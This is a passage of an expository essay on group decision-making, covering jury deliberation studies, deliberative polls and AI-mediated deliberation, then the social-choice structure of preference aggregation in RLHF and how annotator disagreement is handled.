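Suppose the two-camp committee writes down its figures, discusses the project and then writes down new ones. The committee now has two profiles and must choose which one its collective position should summarise.

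### Five hundred mock juries

Galton wanted juries to take the median of their members' figures so that one crank could not inflate the award. Taking the median doesn't help if discussion also changes the middle juror's figure.

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, in *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?*, studied 3,048 jury-eligible people in Phoenix, Arizona, in 509 mock juries of about six. The juries considered punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as a punishment on top of any compensation. Jurors gave their individual judgements before deliberating. Exxon, which had an interest in smaller awards, supported the research, though the paper states that the company bears no responsibility for the analysis.

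In an earlier experiment, the same researchers had asked 899 people in Austin, Texas, about 28 personal injury cases. Some rated how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was or how severely to punish it, on scales from 0 to 6, and others named a sum in dollars. The researchers then drew random sets of twelve answers and treated each set's median as its verdict. One set's ratings predicted another's well, but the dollar verdicts varied greatly. The same happens when people rate the loudness of tones on a scale with no fixed reference point, because each person uses the numbers differently.

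In Phoenix, discussion made these differences worse, and the juries' dollar awards were even less predictable than those of individual jurors. In 21% of cases, the jury awarded at least as much as the highest figure any member had named beforehand.

### Group polarisation or a pull upwards?

Schkade and colleagues reported that large awards became much larger after discussion and small ones became smaller. They took this as an example of group polarisation, the tendency of a group to adopt a more extreme version of the view its members already leaned towards. For instance, people who moderately favour gun control tend to favour it more strongly after talking to one another.

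The term "group polarisation" is confusing because the group need not split into camps. If nine members who want between 60 and 80 all end up at 90 after discussion, the group has polarised, even though its members are now unanimous.

Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that members who lean the same way mostly offer each other arguments for that side. The other is that people want to look good by the group's standards and adjust their positions once they learn what those standards are. Learning what others think has a similar effect even without discussion, so a chair who circulates everyone's figures before the meeting may change those figures by doing so.

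A year later, the same three researchers gave a different account of the dollar awards in *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000). They found that a jury's award was systematically higher than the median of the figures its members gave before deliberating. They attributed this "severity shift" to arguments for a higher award being more persuasive than arguments for a lower one, which they called a rhetorical asymmetry. Punishment ratings still followed the older pattern, in which high ratings rose and low ones fell.

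Under both explanations, a jury that starts out harsh should raise its award. A lenient jury should lower its award if group polarisation is at work, but raise it if arguments for more money have the advantage. The two papers describe small awards differently, so the increase in large awards is the safer finding.

Some of the shift could also come from compromise. Suppose six jurors want awards of $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $5 million. The median is $150,000. If they drop the highest and lowest figures and average the rest, they get $212,500, which is above the median even though no juror has persuaded another. But this kind of compromise can't reach the highest juror's figure, so it doesn't explain the 21% of verdicts that did.

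### How much does the median member count?

Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2015), in *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, measured each member's influence directly. They placed 130 students in groups of five and gave them two kinds of decision with no correct answer. In one, a stranger had sent the group a gift of up to ten tokens, which the experimenters tripled, and the group decided how many to send back on the same terms. In the other, the group made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $6.00 or $4.80, and a riskier one, which paid $11.50 or $0.30.

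Before each discussion, the five members secretly wrote down what they thought the group should do. There was a 50% chance that one of these choices, drawn at random, would take effect for everyone, so nobody had a reason to misstate theirs. The members then talked in a private room and reached a group decision however they liked.

The table shows how far the group's decision moved, on average, when a member's own choice was one unit higher.

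| Member's place in the group | Gifts (tokens returned) | Lotteries (safe choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Second lowest | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Second highest | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Highest | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The weights in each column add up to about 1, so the decision was roughly a weighted average of the members' choices. Ambrus and colleagues could reject the idea that only the median member matters. They could also reject equal weights for all five members, though less firmly for the lotteries. In the lottery task, the most cautious member also had some influence, perhaps because caution is easy to argue for.

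The paper concludes that the median member has the most influence, but in decisions about gifts the members on either side of the median had about as much. After adjusting for differences between sessions, the weights of the three middle members were 0.33, 0.34 and 0.34. These groups' decisions were therefore close to the average of the members' figures with the highest and lowest left out.

One explanation is a bargaining model in which a randomly chosen member proposes a figure each round, and the group adopts it if a majority accepts. Otherwise they try again, and the delay leaves everyone worse off. Very patient members wait for something better, so only figures close to the median can pass. Very impatient members accept the first proposal, so each member has an equal chance of getting their favourite figure, and the average result is the mean of those favourites. If members are moderately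 patient, those near the median can get their own figures accepted, but extreme members cannot.

On the two-camp committee, the impatient version is equivalent to choosing a member at random and adopting that member's budget. Each meeting therefore sets the budget at either 10 or 90, and 45.6 is the average over many meetings. The experiment is not strong evidence for the model, because the researchers did not measure patience and the model can fit a wide range of behaviour.

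The groups sent back fewer tokens than the mean of what their members had wanted. Earlier studies had called this a "selfish shift" and looked for reasons why people become less generous in groups. Here the shift came mainly from how the members' preferences were distributed. A few generous members raised the mean, while the groups ended up near the median. Anyone who compares a group's decision only with the mean of its members' views may therefore conclude that members changed their minds when the group had only settled near the median of their original views.

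Some members did change their minds, though. In later lottery tasks, the member who had been most cautious moved about 57% of the way towards the group's previous choice, and the boldest moved about 31%. Chance may explain part of this, since someone who made an extreme choice partly by mistake will probably make a more ordinary one next time. Still, discussion seems to have brought the most extreme members closer to the group, whereas it pushed the juries' awards further apart. One likely reason is that the students' scales had fixed ends, while the dollar scale had no upper limit.

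### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Discussion can also change how people rank the options without bringing people closer to agreement. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, looked for this in nine deliberative polls on 13 issues. The organisers of a deliberative poll interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing materials and invite them to a weekend of moderated discussions and sessions with competing experts. They then repeat the questions from the first interview.

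Suppose participants are ranking coal, gas and wind power, and some begin with rankings that fit no common pattern. Over the weekend they learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They can then place all three on a line from cheap to clean and form single-peaked preferences along it. List and colleagues call this meta-agreement, because people agree about what is at issue but not about what to do.

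The researchers looked for the left-to-right order of the options that made the largest share of participants' rankings single-peaked. After discussion, that share rose by 10 percentage points on average. It rose by 14 points on the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 12 on three that had received a moderate amount. On the three most prominent issues, including the future of the British monarchy, it fell by just under one point, perhaps because people had already thought about them.

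The largest increase, from 52% to 80%, came in New Haven, Connecticut, where residents discussed whether neighbouring towns should share their property-tax revenue. The table shows how many participants ranked each option first.

| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full local control | 43 | 23 |
| Voluntary agreements between towns | 14 | 51 |
| State incentives to share | 48 | 44 |
| State requirement to share | 15 | 12 |

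Before the discussion, state incentives were the Condorcet winner, meaning they beat every other option in head-to-head majority votes. Voluntary agreements took their place afterwards, although the participants' first choices were about as scattered as before. The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the 13 issues, but agreement on a first choice increased on only four.

Two further results suggest that the discussion was responsible. Half of the New Haven participants discussed tax sharing first, and half discussed the local airport first. In each half, views on tax sharing became more single-peaked mostly or entirely while that half was discussing it. Across the issues where List and colleagues could measure knowledge, the share with single-peaked rankings also rose by 15 percentage points among participants who finished the weekend well informed, but by only 5 among the others.

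These findings strengthen the case for the median, which requires single-peaked preferences both to win every majority vote and to be strategyproof. They offer little help with the two-camp committee, whose members may already have single-peaked preferences and still be split five to four. A shared line can also leave people out, since a participant who cares mainly about jobs has no obvious place on a line from cheap to clean.

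In *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, Fishkin (2025) argues that deliberation can also reduce political polarisation. Fishkin directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and has a stake in the method, but the claim need not conflict with the jury study. Deliberative polls have moderators and balanced materials. Participants also finish by filling in surveys about their own views instead of voting, as a reporter for Democracy Journal observed at one of these polls. They have less reason to give in to group pressure than jurors who must reach a verdict together.

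### AI as the mediator

A group can also discuss through software that drafts its position. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, presented in 2024, uses two language models. Participants write their opinions, one model drafts possible group statements, and the other predicts how strongly each participant would endorse each one. The participants then criticise the chosen draft, and the system revises it.

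*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. The margin is modest, and some of it may reflect better writing, since participants valued the statements' clarity as well as their apparent impartiality (*Agora*, 2026).

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first drafts weighted each side in proportion to its size, much as a mean does. After the round of criticism, the statements gave minorities more than proportional weight, perhaps because people who dislike a draft have more to say about it. The groups also ended up less divided than they began, so the machine was not just summarising fixed opinions.

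It is less clear whether high endorsement makes a statement the group's own. One critic, Volpe, argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching consensus. Others want participants to be able to trace how a statement used their contributions and to contest the result. This matters most when a statement is vague, since people may endorse it because each side reads it differently, as with the Polis consultation on Uber.

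*Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators do not save participants any effort, since people must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores delegating the deliberation to AI representatives instead. This would allow far more people to take part, but they would not hear the arguments themselves. A position their representatives reached could hardly count as their considered view until they had read and accepted it.

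### Which compromises do people think are fair?

If discussion ends in a compromise, members may still ask whether it is fair. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked American adults, as outsiders, which of three health proposals was the best compromise for three equally large groups described to them. For example, one proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for the first group and by $101 for each of the other two, while another cut it by $51 for everyone.

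The first proposal has the larger sum of benefits, 203 against 153. The second has the larger product, 132,651 against 10,201, because a tiny benefit for one group greatly reduces the product. Nash's bargaining solution also maximises a product. Where the two rules gave different results, 54% to 76% of answers favoured the proposal with the larger product, depending on which charts participants saw, and 11% to 18% favoured the one with the larger sum.

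Maximizing the sum of benefits and maximizing their product give very different budgets for the two-camp committee. Suppose each member's benefit from a budget is 100 minus its distance from their ideal point. The sum is then largest at the median, 10, but the product is largest at 43.3, which is close to the mean. The product's maximum also depends on the number from which we subtract the distance. If that number is 200 instead of 100, the product is largest at 32.2. This problem did not arise in the experiment because the researchers stated the benefits as definite amounts.

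The result is good evidence that people dislike leaving one group with almost nothing, but the question may have encouraged that response by asking for a "compromise" instead of the best decision. Many participants also struggled with the numbers. When both rules favoured the same proposal, only 42% picked it without charts. And the participants had nothing at stake, whereas the five low members would have to give up a budget they could win by voting.

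### Before or after?

*Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice* (List 2017) reports wide agreement among political theorists that democratic decisions need reasoned and well-informed discussion as well as voting. The best reason to prefer the view people hold after discussion is that they know more when they form it. In the deliberative polls, participants' share of correct answers to factual questions rose by about 22 percentage points. Someone who backs coal because they mistakenly believe it is clean does not really want what they are asking for, just as Fred did not really want the empty box. Discussion can also turn a summary of members' views into a common attitude, because members find out what the others think.

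But only the people who took part in the discussion hold the view they reached through it. In the deliberative poll on whether Australia should become a republic, the number of participants who ranked a president appointed by parliament first rose from 69 before the discussion to 209 afterwards. Voters nationwide rejected that proposal in 1999, when the only alternative was keeping the Queen. The poll is evidence of what Australians might have wanted after a weekend of discussion, so it would have been wrong to report it as what they wanted at the time.

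Not every change in a group's position comes from learning. If a view rests on the evidence, another group from the same public that hears the same evidence should reach a similar view. The juries' dollar awards differed too much to meet this standard, and discussion increased the differences. The punishment ratings suggest a partial remedy. Schkade and colleagues propose that juries rate the defendant's conduct on a fixed scale and that the legal system convert the rating into money.

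A committee that sets a budget can collect sealed figures before and after its meeting. If members changed their figures because they learned something, such as the result of a bridge inspection, the later figures are the better measure of the group's position. If the only reason anyone can give is that the others seemed to want more, the committee should use the earlier figures.

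## Preference data from many people in AI training

Developers of AI chatbots face the committee's problem on a much larger scale. They collect opinions from many people who disagree about politics, manners and risk, and usually train a single system on all these opinions.

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer shows people, called annotators, two answers to the same question and asks which is better. It pools the comparisons and uses them to fit a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. It then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

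The pooled data usually leave out who made each comparison, so the fitting procedure settles disagreements and the developer never explicitly decides how. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the formulas that developers minimise in training as implicit aggregation rules.

### A Borda count in disguise

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. If r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of two answers, then

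predicted share who prefer a to b = 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

The formula predicts 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when one leads by 1 and 95% when it leads by 3. It treats disagreement as random error around one true set of rewards. If annotators really want different things, there may be no set of rewards that fits all the comparisons, and the fitted rewards have to be a compromise.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this compromise ranks the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the sum of the shares of annotators who prefer it to each of the other answers. Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often and each answer can have any reward. If the model predicts a lower count for an answer than the actual one, slightly raising that answer's reward improves the fit, and if it predicts a higher count,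 slightly lowering the reward does. The predicted and actual counts are therefore equal for every answer at the best fit.

The actual total is the answer's Borda score divided by the number of annotators. If we count each answer as tying with itself, every total rises by one half, and all answers are compared against the same list. An answer's predicted total then depends only on its own reward, and rises with it. So an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

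In a ten-person version of an example from the paper, six annotators rank three answers abc, three rank them bca and one ranks them cba. Answer a is the favourite of six annotators and beats each of the other answers by six votes to four. But it gets 12 Borda points, while b gets 13 and c gets 5. The fitted rewards are 1.03 for a, 1.17 for b and 0 for c.

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Fitted prediction |
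|---|---|---|
| a is better than b | 60% | 46% |
| a is better than c | 60% | 74% |
| b is better than c | 90% | 76% |

The totals for option *a* match, since 60 + 60 = 46 + 74, but the model wrongly predicts that most people prefer option *b* to option *a*.

In the original example, a is worth 10 to the six people who like it and nothing to the other four, while b is worth 3 to nine people and 1 to the tenth. The average benefit is 6 for a and 2.8 for b. The method doesn't choose a, even though it has both majority support and the greater total benefit, because comparisons don't record how much people care. One could still defend b as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last, while four annotators rank a last.

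When there are only two answers, the Borda count is a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants, most of them from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. This saves the majority a little time but may seriously harm poorer students.

The Borda count also depends on which options are on the list. Without c, answer a would win by six votes to four. Chatbots make this problem worse because they can produce many versions of the same answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, though someone must then decide how to measure similarity.

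Training can turn a small lead into a large one. In the idealised case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training. If a and b start out equally likely, b gets 54% of their combined probability when β is 1, and 95% when β is 20.

The Borda result is an idealisation, because real reward models calculate rewards from features that many answers share, so changing one reward changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that such a model can give the lower reward to an answer that every annotator prefers. Some developers replace each split vote with the majority's choice before fitting the model. This leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win and would put answer a first here.

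### Can annotators gain by lying?

Under the Borda count, people can change the winner by misreporting their rankings. In this example, two of the six who like a could make it win by falsely ranking b last.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, seem to disagree, since they find that pooled RLHF is strategyproof in one idealised case. Their result depends on the chatbot choosing between pairs of answers at random, using the fitted predictions as probabilities. Because the totals match, each answer wins as often overall as it would if we drew an annotator at random for each pair and followed that person's choice, and nobody can gain by lying in such a lottery.

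The result also requires that annotators make no random errors, that their preferences are weighted sums of known features, and that the chatbot gets the same mix of questions in use as in training. If the developer instead trains the chatbot towards the answer with the highest reward, it favours the Borda winner, and annotators can gain by lying about their preferences. RLHF normally includes this kind of training, so this case seems closer to practice.

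### Averaging moral preferences

Another approach is to model each person separately and average the models. Researchers proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online study in which millions of people judged dilemmas about self-driving cars, such as whether to sacrifice young passengers or elderly pedestrians. The proposal gives each participant a preference vector, a list of weights on the features of an outcome. The car would then follow the average vector.

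*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines this proposal for a population of a majority and a minority, where the members of each group share one vector of weights. Doubling all the weights in a vector doesn't change any choice, so only its direction matters. The angle between the two vectors measures how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree on half of randomly drawn dilemmas, and at 180 degrees they disagree on all of them.

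Even when everyone is honest, the minority wins less than its share of the disputed cases. The table applies their model to minorities of two different sizes.

| Angle between the groups | Disputes won by a minority of 30% | Disputes won by a minority of four ninths |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 26% | 43% |
| 150° | 13% | 35% |
| 170° | 4% | 20% |

When the majority's and minority's vectors point in nearly opposite directions, most of the minority's weight cancels out against the majority's, and the result points mostly in the majority's direction. The mean of the committee's budgets avoids this problem because it gives a minority influence in proportion to its size.

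Strategic reporting makes things worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can shift its own report far enough the other way to bring the average back to its true vector. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better by changing its report. With a minority of four ninths, a stable outcome exists only if the angle is below about 127 degrees.

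The coordinate-wise median removes the incentive to lie, but in this model the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following a randomly chosen person is also strategyproof, and it gives the minority a chance of deciding equal to its share of the group. But the usual objection to lotteries, that they leave the outcome to chance, is hard to dismiss when the decision is whom a car should hit.

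The strategic result assumes that people know the group sizes and can report their vectors directly. Website visitors who judge a few dilemmas would struggle to do this. The loss under honest reporting is the more practical worry because it doesn't depend on strategic behavior.

### The price of honest feedback

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask what must be given up to remove annotators' incentive to lie. They assume that each annotator values an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and that the developer wants the greatest average benefit.

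In an example adapted from theirs, one annotator cares only about clarity and another only about politeness. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on politeness. A has the larger total benefit, 1 against 0.75. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike politeness as much as they like clarity, A's reported total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises that annotator's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75. In the worst case, one annotator's lie can eliminate almost all of the total benefit.

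They prove that with *k* annotators and no further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit, or a ninth for nine annotators. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must behave either like a dictatorship or like a choice between two answers fixed in advance. The dictator may want what everyone else hates, and the two fixed answers may be almost worthless to everybody.

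Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this bound by assuming that the chatbot can adjust each feature independently. Their method, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, fits a separate set of weights, with a margin of error, to each annotator's comparisons. It then takes the median weight on each feature across annotators. It scores each way of training the chatbot by the lowest benefit that the margins of error allow, and picks the one with the highest score.

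The method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can shift the median and let an annotator gain slightly by lying. The upper limit on this gain halves when each annotator supplies four times as many comparisons, provided the comparisons cover the chatbot's possible behaviours equally well.

Like other methods that use a median, this one can reduce the average benefit. Suppose five annotators give formality a weight of −1 and four give it a weight of 3. The mean weight is 0.78, so a formal chatbot produces the greater average benefit. The median is −1, so the method makes the chatbot informal. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this loss shrinks as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow, but the proof relies on the median approaching the mean. In a population with lopsided views, the median and mean can remain different however many people take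 part.

The assumption about features is also hard to meet. A chatbot can't always make its answers more detailed without making them longer, and the guarantee doesn't apply where features conflict.

### What other methods would do with two camps

Researchers have proposed many alternatives, each based on a different idea of a collective position. Suppose five annotators prefer answer A, four prefer answer B, and everyone has the same amount at stake.

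| Method | Collective position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | Borda winner | A |
| Median of weights | Middle weight on each feature | The larger camp's side of each feature |
| MaxMin | Best result for the worst-off group | A and B half the time each |
| Random annotator | One person's choice, drawn by lot | A with probability 5/9 |
| Maximal lottery | A lottery that no other lottery beats | A |
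| Separate models | One position for each group | A for one group, B for the other |
| Calibrated set | Several reward models with weights | A with weight 5/9, B with weight 4/9 |

MaxMin protects small groups best, but it ignores their size. Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that annotators can manipulate it. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a milder version that maximises average benefit while keeping everyone above a chosen floor. In effect, it gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor.

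They tested this on the preferences of 2,387 annotators over chatbot answers. Maximising the average, pooled RLHF and following a random annotator all left some people worse off than if the chatbot had chosen between answers at random. Floors prevented this, but lowered the average benefit. Most of that reduction came from accommodating a small number of people. Whether it is justified depends on how badly those people would otherwise fare, as with the veto in Polis.

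Maximal lotteries do much less for minorities than one might expect from the name. To compare two lotteries, we draw an answer from each and count how many annotators prefer each answer, averaging over many draws. A maximal lottery is one that no other lottery beats in this comparison. If one answer beats every other in majority votes, the maximal lottery always chooses it, even if a minority prefers another answer. It mixes answers only when there is no such winner. For example, if three equal groups rank the answers abc, bca and cab, each answer gets a third of the probability.

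The main argument for maximal lotteries is that they limit the worst-case loss of total benefit. Halpern and colleagues report that, when annotators' choices respond sharply to differences in benefit, no method that uses one anonymous comparison per person has a better worst case. The standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad. A developer could adopt maximal lotteries to limit the average loss, but would need another method to protect a permanent minority.

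When users can each have their own chatbot, the developer can avoid a compromise by grouping annotators by demographics or by their answers, then training a separate reward model for each group. The developer must then decide again where to draw the boundaries between clusters. Halpern and colleagues also warn that closely personalised chatbots may reinforce what their users already think.

In 2025, some of the same researchers proposed calibrated sets, which don't require predefined groups. The developer fits a few reward models and weights them so that if 60% of annotators prefer a to b, the models that score a above b have about 60% of the weight. The chatbot can then show several answers, let users choose, or draw a model at random.

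These models need not correspond to real camps. The ten annotators from the earlier example split 60–40, 60–40 and 90–10 on the three pairs. Five people who rank the answers abc, three who rank them bca, one who ranks them bac and one who ranks them cab would produce the same splits.

Anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish annotators who are nearly indifferent between two answers from annotators divided into two bitterly opposed camps, because both groups can split evenly. Halpern and colleagues report that even two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such groups apart, under some assumptions about their preferences. Developers who want to protect minorities should therefore record which comparisons came from the same person.

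### Do annotators have stable preferences?

All these methods assume that annotators' answers express preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers do not. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and that they form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

The paper looks for signs of this in two datasets of people's ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same person's ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful requests were, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

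Such inconsistency did not cancel out in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Filtering out the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests.

It is less clear that the filtered verdicts are better. People who rate almost everything as very harmful will look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary. Filtering may then favour strict annotators rather than careful ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such filtering improves reward models.

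Some of the inconsistency may also be reasonable, because only three of the seven pairs of requests in the PluriHarms analysis had the same meaning. Among those three, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points, which is still a lot for questions about safety. Asking annotators some questions twice would be a cheap way to detect such inconsistency.

Even annotators who answer consistently may interpret the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, they could agree completely about what each answer offers and still choose differently. A developer should clarify the question before treating their disagreement as a conflict of values.

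### Samples, witnesses or authorities?

How a developer should handle disagreement among annotators also depends on why it asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's judgement to cases it has no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either as witnesses to some fact or as a sample of what the community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, like a small legislature.

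If annotators are stand-ins for the developer, disagreement among them is error, and the developer can overrule them. If they are witnesses, the developer should choose people who know the subject, and a majority vote may be a sensible way to find the truth. If they are a sample, the developer should choose them to match the population and keep the percentages, since a 55–45 split is part of what it wanted to learn. If they are authorities, they must be representative, the developer must agree to be bound by them, and the choice of rule for combining their answers becomes a question of fairness.

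Dropping raters who contradict themselves makes sense when raters act as witnesses, but when they act as a legislature, it takes away their vote. If those raters tend to be more lenient about harm, dropping them also makes the resulting rules stricter.

Developers have described these roles differently. In a 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time, and settled difficult cases themselves. Anthropic's researchers wrote the same year, of helpfulness and harmlessness, that they mostly "let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". They did not select annotators for agreement, though Coyne notes that the researchers also discussed hard cases with the annotators.

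These statements concern disagreement with or among hired annotators, which is narrower than disagreement among the public. Anthropic's paper suggested that a wider range of people could help decide what data to use. A later method, Collective Constitutional AI, goes further by letting a group chosen to represent the public pick the written principles a model learns to follow. Coyne sees this as partly a transfer of authority.

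Even a representative group can be divided, so it needs a rule for making decisions. Coyne treats majority rule as the natural starting point, particularly when people vote on many issues. A developer that keeps the power to overrule the group should say so, because otherwise it can blame the public for its own decisions.
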